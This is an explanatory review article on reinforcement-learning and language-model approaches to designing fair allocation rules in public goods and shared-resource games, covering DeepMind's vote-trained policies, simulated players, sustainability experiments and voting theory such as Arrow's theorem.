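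The voting formula rewarded payouts relative to endowments, which pushed the policy towards building a large fund and favouring poorer players, though nobody trained it to score well on either measure. The real voters gave no sign of rewarding either quality for its own sake.

### Human referees

The three fixed formulas were a limited test of the policy, because a person who could watch the game and react might divide the fund better. In Experiment 4, Koster and colleagues trained 61 people who had played the game before to act as referees, and paid them £2 for every vote they won.

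The referees trained for 30 to 60 minutes, according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. They read instructions, answered a 14-question quiz about the game and divided the fund for virtual players in three ten-round games. After each game they learned how many virtual votes they had won. They were unknowingly competing against the vote-trained policy, since the computer simulated the same players under both the referee and the policy. Before the real game they took the quiz again, scoring 94.6 per cent on average, and practised for five more rounds.

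Each referee then served one new group of four, with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4). The group also played a game under the policy, and the researchers again varied the order of the two games. The policy won 62.4 per cent of the votes according to the published paper and 63.3 per cent according to the preprint. Some players dropped out, leaving 219 votes from the 61 games. In the 43 games that everyone finished, the policy won 62.2 per cent of 172 votes.

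Speed could have biased the comparison, because a neural network divides the fund instantly and players who wait less earn more per hour. The researchers therefore delayed the policy's decisions, using response times drawn from an earlier group of human referees. The delays averaged 40 seconds, slightly longer than the 33 seconds human referees took in the main experiment. Faster human referees did not win significantly more or fewer votes.

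The referees were less willing than the policy to give the head player a very small share, and they gave tail players too little extra for contributing a large part of a small endowment. Overall, their payouts depended less on what people had contributed, even though the referees, unlike the policy, could remember earlier rounds and reward or punish players for their record.

Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair division. But the referees had far less practice at this game than the policy, which had divided the fund in about 5 million simulated games (half of those run in training). Each referee had practised on three and a half games. The referees also had only about half a minute each round to work out four shares. People given a week to write a rule, or a group of economists, might have done much better.

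At the same endowments, the policy won 70.3 per cent of votes against strict egalitarian division, 66.7 per cent against libertarian division and 51.8 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 62.4 per cent against the human referees, which suggests that they would have won more votes by applying the liberal egalitarian formula than by using their judgement. The comparison is indirect because different groups cast these votes.

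Human referees competed against the policy with only one set of endowments, (10, 4, 4, 4). The researchers chose it because it was among the hardest for the policy and required a careful balance between the head player's coins and the tail players' votes. They passed over (10, 2, 2, 2), where the policy had done worst, partly because a tail player there can give only 0, 1 or 2 coins.

Players did not know which referee was human, so their votes could not depend on whether they trusted a person more than a policy. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred a person had they known. They also leave open whether people would vote differently after reading a description of a policy instead of playing under it.

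### Repeating the result

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same laboratory. In 2022, Balaguer and colleagues trained a second policy for the same game, starting from a random policy and without a fixed rival. In each of seven stages, new groups played two games under identical copies of the current policy and voted for the game they preferred, so any difference between the games came from how people happened to play. The researchers used the votes to fit a model of voting instead of assuming a formula. The study had 1,656 participants and used about a quarter as many games as the first study.

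The finished policy won 54.3 per cent of new players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, close to the first policy's 53.8. The result was just short of the usual standard for significance (P < 0.06). Balaguer and colleagues report that the finished policy won at least half the votes at every set of endowments, including (10, 2, 2, 2), where the first policy had lost. On contributions, surplus and inequality, it only matched the liberal egalitarian rule.

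It also learned a similar threshold, which is better evidence than the vote that the first policy's shape did not arise by chance. The penalty grew during training. With endowments of (10, 8, 8, 8), if each tail player gives 2 coins and the head player gives nothing, the policy after the fourth stage gives the head player about 17 per cent of the fund, or 1.6 coins. After the seventh stage, it gives the head player 6.1 per cent, or 0.6 coins.

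DeepMind's public *hcmd dai* repository contains the data from the original experiments and a notebook for loading them, so anyone could check the weak cell with a two-tailed test or compare head players' contributions. As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a reanalysis or replication.

*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports a related preregistered study in which groups of five played 25 rounds with 10 coins each. Some groups divided the fund equally, while others voted in every round on how to divide it, at a cost per vote of 0, 1 or 3 coins. By contrast, Koster and colleagues' players voted once, for free, on a screen that appeared automatically, so their policy never had to appeal to people who might not think voting was worth the cost.

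## Models of people used in place of people

Real people cast the votes in these experiments, but simulated people played almost all the games used to train the policy, because real players would have cost too much. For *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars on 1,242 ten-round games, or about 32 dollars a game. At that price, the 10 million games used for the first vote-trained policy would have cost about 330 million dollars.

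Training with real people would also be slow. It takes 10,000 updates, each of which builds on the one before, and four people need about seven minutes to play ten rounds. Even with 4,096 people playing at once, training would take seven weeks around the clock. With simulated players, Balaguer and colleagues could train a policy in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

Replacing people with simulated players brings back the paradox that Tacchetti and colleagues describe. The simulated players have to predict how people would behave under rules that nobody has lived under. No existing data can settle that, so the designer has to assume something, for example that people pursue their own interests, that they will keep behaving as they have so far, or that a language model has learned enough about people to stand in for them.

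### Players who follow their own interest

A designer who assumes self-interest needs no human data. *The Good Shepherd*, another study from the same laboratory, uses a very simple player of this kind. In it, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) reduce a player's whole strategy to one number, the fraction of the endowment to contribute. After each round, the player works out how their own return would change if they raised this fraction slightly while the others kept theirs the same. If the return would rise, the player raises the fraction, and if it would fall, the player lowers it. The steeper the change in the return, the bigger the adjustment:

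$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i + \gamma\,\frac{\partial\,\text{return}_i}{\partial \rho_i}$$

The learning rate γ is 0.1, and the researchers count 10 coins as 1 unit. Under equal division, a player with endowment e loses 0.6e units by going from contributing nothing to contributing everything, so the slope is −0.6e. A player with 10 coins therefore lowers the fraction they contribute by 0.06 each round and, starting from one half, reaches zero after nine updates. A player with 2 coins lowers it by only 0.012 and still contributes 38 per cent after ten updates.

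Poor players learn five times more slowly than rich ones because the rule measures the slope in coins but adjusts a fraction. Self-interest does not require this difference, so even a model that assumes only selfishness must also assume how quickly people learn. That assumption can affect which policy looks best.

In Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues tested whether a policy could win votes without any human training data. They replaced the virtual players with rational players, who learned to maximise their own expected return, and otherwise trained a policy as before. Then 736 new people played under both this policy and the original vote-trained one.

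When endowments were unequal, the policy trained on rational players paid mainly the three tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and groups produced a clearly lower surplus than under the original policy. Across all groups, the original policy won 421 of 736 votes, or 57.2 per cent. The two policies roughly tied when endowments were equal, where the original won 71 of 148 votes (47.9 per cent in the published paper). The original therefore won 350 of the 588 votes in unequal groups, or 59.5 per cent.

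With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), a policy might win votes by neglecting the head player. Suppose the tail players give everything and the head player gives 5 coins. A policy that divides the fund among the tail players alone pays each of them 9.1 coins, compared with 7.8 under the liberal egalitarian rule. If the head player stops giving, they each get only 6.4. The advantage lasts only while he keeps contributing, so the policy's success depends on how quickly he notices the neglect.

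The simulated head players probably kept contributing for longer than the real ones did, because otherwise the policy would have been unlikely to learn to neglect them. If so, the rational players failed because they were too slow to act on their own interests, even though they were meant to model self-interest. A real head player who stops paying into a fund that gives him nothing back is behaving as self-interest predicts. The result therefore doesn't show that people were irrational, although Koster and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether a designer needs to model human cognitive biases.

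The tie suggests that human data matter less when endowments are equal. Everyone then gains from a policy that rewards contributions, and the designer doesn't need to know exactly how people will respond. With unequal endowments, a policy that seeks the tail players' votes does best by taking as much from the head player as he will tolerate, and the group can lose all his coins if the policy misjudges his tolerance slightly. The evidence for the tie is thin, though, because it comes from 37 groups. Even if all 148 votes were independent, the result would be consistent with a true vote share anywhere from 40 to 56 per cent.

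Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for designing mechanisms with AI. Experiment 3 supports this only in comparison with one model of rational players. In Experiment 2, the liberal egalitarian formula, which requires no human data, did about as well as the vote-trained policy in the most unequal groups. It lost to that policy where endowments were closer to equal.

### Letting the players learn first

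Simulated players who learn create another difficulty because the policy is learning at the same time. If both adapt at similar speeds, the policy always suits how the players behaved a moment ago. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues dealt with the problem in the AI Economist by phasing in taxes.

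Bilevel training separates the players' learning from the policy's. In *The Good Shepherd*, the inner loop takes a new set of random players through ten rounds of learning under a fixed policy. The outer loop then adds up the players' returns over all ten rounds, adjusts the policy slightly to raise that total, and starts again with new players, repeating this 5,000 times. Because each group starts afresh, the policy is never repeatedly adjusted to one group as that group learns.

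Balaguer and colleagues adjust the policy by calculating how a small change in it would have altered every step of the players' learning, which requires access to the players' inner workings. They also tested, only in two-player games, a version that doesn't need this access. In that version, the computer makes 256 randomly altered copies of the policy and moves the policy towards the copies that did well.

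The total includes the early rounds, so the policy earns a higher total if players learn to contribute quickly. Under the libertarian rule, selfish players would all eventually contribute everything, but a player with 2 coins who follows the update rule above raises the contributed fraction by only 0.012 a round. A policy that rewards contributions more steeply speeds this up. The trained policy produced higher total returns than equal, random, libertarian and liberal egalitarian division, both in simulation and with 236 groups of real people whose endowments were equivalent to (10, 5, 4, 3).

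The workers in *LLM Economist* also need time to adapt to new taxes. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best attainable social welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it changed them every 128 steps. Waiting longer brought no further gain.

*The Good Shepherd* and Experiment 3 seem to disagree. Both trained a policy on self-interested players in unequal groups, but only the policy from *The Good Shepherd* did well with people. The difference is probably due to the objectives. Rewarding contributions raises total returns even if people learn a little faster or slower than the model predicts. A policy that maximises votes has to find the point at which the head player gives up, where errors matter much more. The evidence from *The Good Shepherd* is also weaker than it looks, because many people dropped out and were replaced by random players, whose responses made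 up 39 per cent of the total and had to be discarded.

### Players copied from data

Models that imitate human players don't require researchers to specify what people want. But they are reliable only under policies similar to those in their training data, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the models' predictions can be quite poor under other policies.

One reason is that different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a head player gives 5 coins in every round under the liberal egalitarian rule. He may accept a poor return for the group's sake, or he may not have noticed that he is losing money. A network can predict his 5 coins perfectly without distinguishing between these explanations, but they lead to different predictions for a policy that pays him nothing. Observing more rounds under the same rule won't help much to tell them apart.

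Models that imitate players can also miss a shift from one equilibrium to another. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which few people want until enough others have one, after which almost everyone buys one. A model trained only on the early years would predict slow growth and miss the jump. Contributions to a common fund could jump in the same way if people give because others do, and a new policy might trigger the jump. Models based on incentives can in principle predict such jumps, but they depend on people's preferences, which are hard to work out in full because people rarely show what they would do away from an equilibrium.

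*HCMD-zero* deals with this by collecting human data more often and limiting how much the policy, which starts out random, can change between collections. In each cycle, new groups play and vote under the current policy, and the researchers refit their models of contributions and votes to all the data collected so far. The policy then trains against a copy of itself on those models for 2,000 updates.

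The voting model takes 120 numbers from each game as input, covering every player's endowment, contribution and payout in each round. A vote can therefore depend on what other players received, which the formula in the first study ruled out. After each cycle, every version of the policy competes against the others for simulated votes. The process stops when the newest version no longer gains a meaningful advantage, which happened after seven cycles.

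Balaguer and colleagues chose 2,000 updates as a compromise. More updates would take the policy further from anything the players had experienced, while fewer would require more rounds of paid data collection. In the last cycle they allowed 10,000, so the policy moved furthest from its data just before the final test.

The researchers also checked how well each model of the players predicted later groups. On contributions from the fourth cycle, the second-cycle model did 23.3 per cent worse than the fourth-cycle model, and the third-cycle model did 13.8 per cent worse. They take this as evidence that people's behaviour shifted as the policy changed. Behaviour probably did shift, but the comparison would favour the fourth-cycle model even if it hadn't. That model was trained on 270 groups, including the ones it was predicting, while the second-cycle model was trained on 118. The fourth-cycle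 model also had a larger network.

The test with people included only one strong baseline, the liberal egalitarian rule, and the policy's narrow lead over it fell just short of significance, so the test doesn't establish Tacchetti and colleagues' claim that the policy was more popular than strong baselines. *HCMD-zero* does show that a policy can get from random division to roughly the level of the best known rule without anyone supplying a rival policy or a voting formula.

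But real people have to live under the unfinished versions of a policy. Random division does little harm when 10 coins are at stake but would be unacceptable for wages or medical care. Balaguer and colleagues suggest starting from a policy trained on simulated data, and Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from one that is optimal for rational players. Models of rational players might then be useful for a first draft, with human data correcting their mistakes. People who know that their choices will train the policy may also try to steer it, which no model of ordinary play would predict.

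### Language models as workers and representatives

A language model can play a person from a written description, so a designer can simulate people who have never played the game. *LLM Economist* simulates 100 workers with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a short biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution that fits American census data. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week, and a planner sets their taxes.

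In one version, the workers also vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after reading a platform from each candidate. The paper reports that voting raised social welfare further.

The match with census data makes the workers' skills realistic, but it doesn't test how they respond to taxes. The researchers wrote much of that response into the prompts. One example prompt includes the statement that cutting hours lowered the worker's utility and that the worker therefore needs to work more, which is a rational player's update rule put into English. In another version of the simulation, workers lose utility when a tax schedule doesn't suit their biography, and the researchers had language models set the penalty so that being off by one tax bracket would halve a worker's utility. A vote among these workers depends heavily on such choices, so it is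 weak evidence of how Americans would vote.

A biography describes a type of person, but Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to represent particular, though anonymous, people in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They note that models given demographic details can capture the views of broad groups but are less reliable at a finer level. Their work dates back to at least 2023, since *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites a workshop version from that year.

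The setting was a discussion rather than an allocation. People in the UK, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other language models on critiques from 1,828 participants, then had them write critiques on behalf of 462 people. These models could read each person's original opinion but had not seen their critiques.

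One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model (30 billion parameters) generated a response with the same point, while the smaller one (1 billion) generated a response that the draft captured the issue well, which left the mediator with no objection to act on.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative needs to lead the group to an outcome worth as much to the person as if they had taken part themselves, even if it doesn't copy their words. The trained models did well by this standard. When they replaced one or all of the people's critiques, predicted agreement with the final statement changed little or not at all, while untrained models lowered it significantly.

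The test had two weaknesses. Another model estimated the participants' agreement, so no participant confirmed that a representative had spoken for them. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so a single bad representative did little harm. When a separate language model judged the final statements, the representatives gave similar results if they replaced one person and clearly different results only if they replaced the whole group. The test was therefore least able to detect whether people with unusual views, who most need accurate representation, were represented accurately.

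The same standard can apply to the allocation game. A virtual player is good enough if it leads to the same returns and votes as the person would, even if it gets some contributions wrong. But this has to hold under every policy the search might cover, and the more policies there are, the fewer errors are harmless. Jarrett and colleagues used a single fixed mediator, so their representatives never had to work under new rules.

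### Language models as judges of fair shares

A model used in place of people may also have different fairness preferences from theirs. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four language models ten division problems that people had answered in a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

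In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55.1 per cent of people asked proposed this. The third person still envies the first, whose good would be worth 50 to her. Giving her the money instead removes the envy but leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50, and only 12.7 per cent chose this.

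The table shows how often people and models favoured a perfectly equal division.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a division of goods and money | 55.1% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Proposing a division of goods only | 32.6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing from a list (five problems) | not tested | over 60% in each | over 70% in all but one | under 1% overall | under 2% overall |

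*The first two rows each describe one problem.*

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never proposed an equal division, but they usually chose one when it was on a list of options. Their proposals therefore seem to reflect limited skill as well as preferences. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom produces an equal division, and they made errors when comparing values. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely chose an equal division even when it was listed.

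Even when Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other three did so much less often. The order of the goods or people in a prompt also affected the answers. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these percentages don't show how current models would perform, but a designer would still be wise to test a model that stands in for people on the exact task it will perform.

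A simulated public can behave differently when the model changes. Hosseini and Khanna cite experiments in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 cooperated less than their predecessors in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. These two-player games involve the same conflict between individual and group interests as the public goods game.

They also compared two versions of a problem, in which the respondent either divided goods among others or was one of the recipients. The models' answers differed significantly between the versions, while people's did not. In further tests, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share. Even a model that matched people's answers perfectly could be a poor substitute for a voter in the allocation game, because the people in the 2007 study filled in a questionnaire, while the game's players had their own earnings at stake and mostly voted accordingly.

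## Allocation from a shared resource that can run out

In the allocation game, players receive the same endowments every round, so a bad division can discourage contributions but cannot leave anyone with nothing to contribute. But in fisheries, forests and loan funds, what people take today reduces what is there tomorrow, and a stock that falls to zero may never recover. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) built a game with this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. An allocation policy hands out coins first and relies on the recipients to pay some back.

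Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for the rest. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) simulated one with nobody in charge. Twelve self-interested learners gathered apples, which grew back faster where more apples remained nearby and not at all where none did. As the learners got better at gathering, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered once they learned to use a beam that removed another learner for 25 steps, because fewer of them were then gathering at once. When only one learner had the beam, it drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably. Outcomes were more unequal on maps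 where walls made exclusion easier.

Exclusion therefore preserved the apples but reduced equality. An allocation policy can exclude people by giving them nothing, but it might also be able to preserve the resource without excluding anyone permanently.

### Two rounds of the game

The pool starts with 200 coins, which is also the most it can hold. In each round, the policy gives each of four players an endowment $e_i$ from the pool, and each player decides how much of it to pay back. This contribution $c_i$ grows by 40 per cent, and the player keeps the rest. If the pool holds $R_t$ coins in round t, the next round starts with

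$$R_{t+1} = \min\left(200,\; R_t - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\right)$$

Once the pool was empty, it stayed empty and nobody could earn more. Otherwise, games lasted 40 rounds. Players did not know the number of rounds, and their pay depended on what they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to grab coins when they thought the end was near. Koster and colleagues call the total that players keep the "surplus", but "earnings" is clearer because the total is a number of coins, while the surplus in the allocation game is a ratio.

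The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* shows a screen from one opening round. The policy handed out the whole pool, and the players paid back 42 coins, which grew to 58.8. The last two rows of the table show how two simple rules would divide that smaller pool.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First endowment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
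| Contribution | 14 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Coins kept | 36 | 50 | 50 | 22 |
| Next endowment, equal division | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Next endowment, proportional division | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |

If everyone kept paying back the same fraction under equal division, the pool would fall to about 17 coins after the second round and 5 after the third.

When the policy hands out the whole pool, the pool holds steady if players pay back 1/1.4 of their endowments, or about 71 per cent. With a full pool, each player can pay back 36 coins and keep 14. The group then earns 56 coins every round, whereas emptying the pool earns 200 once, so paying back earns more in total after four rounds. But a player who keeps all 50 coins while the others pay back 36 gains 36 coins immediately. The pool falls to 151.2, and under equal division his next endowment drops only from 50 to 37.8. The other three players'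 endowments drop by the same amount, even though they paid back their share.

Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage shared resources themselves by agreeing on rules and penalties. These players could not talk to or punish one another, so the policy alone had to manage the resource. It also had more control than most real authorities, because nobody could take coins it had not released.

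### A policy trained on earnings

Koster and colleagues compared their trained policy with a family of simple rules. If m is the weight on equality, a player's endowment is

$$e_{i,t} = m\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-m)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

Equal division has m = 1, proportional division has m = 0, and a mixed rule has m = ½. Every game began with equal endowments.

While the pool is below its limit, proportional division works like the libertarian rule, and players in effect have private accounts that grow by 40 per cent a round. A player who pays back nothing even once is permanently excluded, because they then receive nothing and have nothing to pay back. If a player repeatedly keeps more than 29 per cent, their account shrinks until they are excluded too, because contributions must be whole coins and a player with less than one coin cannot contribute.

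As in the 2022 experiment, the researchers trained their policy on virtual players, this time using data from 537 games. The objective was new:

$$\max \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\,(e_{i,t} - c_{i,t})$$

The designers chose the objective, which is the total number of coins that players keep. It gives every coin the same weight, so one player keeping 56 coins a round counts as much as four players keeping 14 each. Nobody voted or compared policies during training. All the feedback came from people's behaviour, which determined how the virtual players responded to each endowment.

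The policy network's inputs are the size of the pool and the last round's endowments and contributions. It can leave coins in the pool, and unlike the vote-trained policy, it has a memory of earlier rounds. A version without this memory performed only slightly worse.

In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each policy.

| Policy | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of earnings |
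|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained policy | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The paper gives the 55 per cent as a share of the games that lasted, but that would be 14.3 games. It makes more sense as a share of all 40 games, which would be 22.

Equal and mixed division had low Gini coefficients mainly because the pool collapsed and everyone earned little. The trained policy produced higher earnings than any of the three rules (P = 0.001 against proportional division and P < 0.001 against the other two). Koster and colleagues reported that its earnings were about 150 per cent greater than under proportional division, which could mean either 2.5 or 1.5 times as much. It kept more people in the game than proportional division did, but did not keep the pool going significantly longer.

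The virtual players predicted these results closely. That is encouraging, but their training data included more than 200 games that used prototypes of the trained policy, as well as games that used simple rules. The virtual players also predicted that the pool would eventually run out. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, it lasted 271 rounds on average under the trained policy, 105 under proportional division and 32 under equal division.

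### Strict when the pool is low

The trained policy divided a large pool fairly equally and a small one much less equally. To check that the pool's size caused the difference, the researchers gave the policy false readings of that size in games with virtual players. When the reading was 90 per cent too low, the policy behaved much like proportional division. When the reading was too high, it divided the coins more equally.

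It also stopped giving coins to some players, typically for one to five rounds, and then readmitted them with a larger endowment. The researchers compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player copies the other player's previous move.

A short exclusion can make defection unprofitable. Suppose all four players have been keeping 14 coins a round from a full pool, and one of them instead keeps all 50, gaining 36 coins. If the policy then excludes him for three rounds, he misses 42, so he would have done better to pay back his usual share. The other three can refill the pool in two rounds by paying back 40 coins each and then 48. When he returns, he can again keep 14 coins a round, which he would lose if he were excluded again.

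Permanent exclusion is a stronger threat, but the policy can no longer influence a player it has excluded. People who are new to a game also make mistakes and test limits, and under proportional division a player who keeps everything for a single round is excluded for good. As players drop out, the pool depends on fewer people, and one more mistake may deplete it.

Total earnings need not fall when only one player is left, since that player could take all 200 coins, pay back 143 and keep 57 every round. In simulations, though, lone players paid back more than the pool needed, and the excess was wasted because the pool had a limit. When all four players stayed active, the trained policy brought average contributions close to the sustainable level.

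The evidence that the policy punishes defectors is less consistent than this account suggests. According to the preprint's supplement, the policy sometimes excluded players who had just paid back a sizeable amount. Koster and colleagues also found that endowments were most closely related to contributions in the same round, and inferred that the policy encouraged players to contribute by making generous offers. Part of that relationship is automatic, because players can't pay back more than they receive.

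### A simpler rule

The researchers then wrote a rule with the same general behaviour. It uses the formula above but lets the weight on equality depend on the pool:

$$m = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The rule uses the exponent that gave virtual players the highest earnings. With this exponent, the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule gives a player who paid back nothing in the previous round.

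| Coins in the pool | Weight on equality | Endowment after paying back nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

The delay matters because someone readmitted with a fraction of a coin cannot pay anything back. The rule therefore first rebuilds the pool with help from contributors, then gives the others enough to take part again.

In a second experiment, with 40 new groups per policy, this interpolating rule and the trained policy both produced higher earnings than proportional division and did not differ significantly from each other. The interpolating rule had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three. For a third experiment, the researchers retrained the virtual players and the policy on the larger dataset they now had. They then tested the new policy and the interpolating rule on 80 groups each. The new policy produced higher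 earnings (P < 0.05), while the interpolating rule remained more equal (P < 0.001).

In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained policy or proportional division. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained policy. They fell under proportional division, where players had read that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 per cent, but knowing this was evidently not enough to make them do it.

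### Productive and preferred

The retrained policy achieved its designers' goal better than the interpolating rule, but players liked it less. After the second and third experiments, players rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with eight statements about the policy. They judged the interpolating rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

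A policy trained only on behaviour can score well with a rule that people dislike, as long as they keep paying into the pool. The policy's relatively equal outcomes were also a by-product of training it to raise earnings. Adding a penalty for inequality in simulation improved equality but lowered earnings, so someone still had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

These ratings are weaker evidence of preference than the votes in the 2022 experiment, because each group rated only the policy it played under and the answers did not affect anyone's pay. The explanations also differed. Players under the interpolating rule read how it would respond to a full or nearly empty pool, while those under the trained policy read only that it aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the interpolating rule itself, its more equal results or being told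 how the policy worked, which could also matter for whether a policy is legitimate. Testing both policies without any explanation would help separate these possibilities.

Players might have voted for the more equal rule over the retrained policy. In the 2022 experiment, players mostly chose the policy that paid them better. The retrained policy had the higher total, but much of that could have gone to a few people, so a typical player may have earned more under the more equal rule. All the players came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no demographic data, so the study cannot show whether different groups wanted different rules.

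### Many overlapping pools

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, from June 2026, extends the problem to networks. All its players are simulated, and it uses no human feedback. Each of the 50 individuals has a pool that they share with their neighbours, so someone with four neighbours belongs to five pools. Individuals either cooperate, by contributing to all their pools, or defect. In each step, they may copy a random neighbour's choice, and are more likely to do so if that neighbour earned more. Anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer cooperate.

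Equal division drove cooperation to nearly 0. Proportional division held it at about 0.5, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because defectors became too poor to rejoin. A planner trained to maximize the average level of resources raised cooperation to nearly 1, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, on networks with a few highly connected individuals.

Even if everyone cooperated, equal division could not bring the Gini coefficient much below that 0.3 there. A full pool gives each member 50 units, so an individual with 2 neighbours receives 150 units from three pools, while one with 19 neighbours receives 1,000 from twenty. The researchers calculate that this difference alone produces a Gini coefficient of about 0.31 in a large network of this kind.

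The planner relied on hand-written rules that it imitated early in training. Without them, average cooperation ended at 0.05, and none of eight training runs succeeded. When it imitated equal and proportional division, average cooperation reached 0.61. When it also imitated a version of the interpolating rule from Koster and colleagues, seven of eight runs succeeded. That rule is the closest this study comes to human data.

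The researchers then approximated the planner with mixtures of simple rules. The better mixture depends on both the local level of resources and the number of neighbours each pool's owner has. For owners with only two neighbours, it sometimes reserves almost half of the pool for the owner. For those with three to six, it divides almost everything in proportion to contributions. For the best-connected owners, it divides as much as about a third of the pool equally. When tested on new networks for 20,000 steps, instead of the 200 used in training, this mixture kept cooperation high on every type of network, while the planner's performance declined on some.

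It is not known whether people would cooperate under such a rule. The simulated individuals copy whatever works well for their neighbours, whereas people might object to a rule that treats them differently because of how many connections they have. People might also add or drop connections to get a better deal, which the simulation's fixed networks do not allow. The simulated individuals have no opinions about the rule, so their nearly full cooperation is not evidence that people would choose it.

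## From individual votes to a collective preference

A designer needs an aggregation rule to turn individual preferences into a collective one, even if everyone is asked which allocation policy they prefer and answers honestly. Different reasonable rules can yield different policies from the same votes.

### Majorities, points and Arrow's theorem

A majority prefers one option to another if more than half of the voters rank it higher. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

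Suppose five people rank three allocation policies. Three people rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C, because everyone ranks B first or second while two people rank A last.

If the designer withdraws C, A gets 3 points and B gets 2, so the Borda winner is now A, although no voter has changed how they rank A and B.

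The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 that makes some defect of this kind unavoidable. In its modern form, it concerns two or more voters (but finitely many), who may rank three or more options in any order. An aggregation rule must turn every possible combination of their rankings into one collective ranking. No rule can do so while meeting all three of these conditions:

- **Pareto:** if every voter ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
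- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one, whatever the others want.

The Borda count fails independence, as the withdrawal of C shows. Majority voting on each pair of options meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

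The theorem assumes that voters may hold any rankings and that the aggregation rule uses only those rankings. A designer can therefore avoid its conclusion if the voters' interests are similar enough to rule out cycles, or if the designer has information about how much each person gains or loses.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Majority rule works worst when three people vote on how to divide a fixed sum among themselves. The table shows each person's share under three divisions.

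| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Loses to | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Two-way | 1 and 2 |
| Two-way | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Lopsided | 1 and 3 |
| Lopsided | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Equal | 2 and 3 |

Each division loses to another by 2 votes to 1, so a majority would always vote to replace whichever is in force.

Adding more divisions to the list doesn't help. In any division, at least one person has something. Taking that person's share and splitting it between the other two makes both better off, so the new division wins 2–1. In a group of four, the same move wins 3–1. When the size of the fund is fixed and any division is allowed, there is never a Condorcet winner.

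### Why the tournament found no cycle

Koster and colleagues report no cycles among the nine rules in the tournament they used to choose a rival. They don't explain why or state which endowments the tournament used, but the likely reason is that the rules gave most players the same interest.

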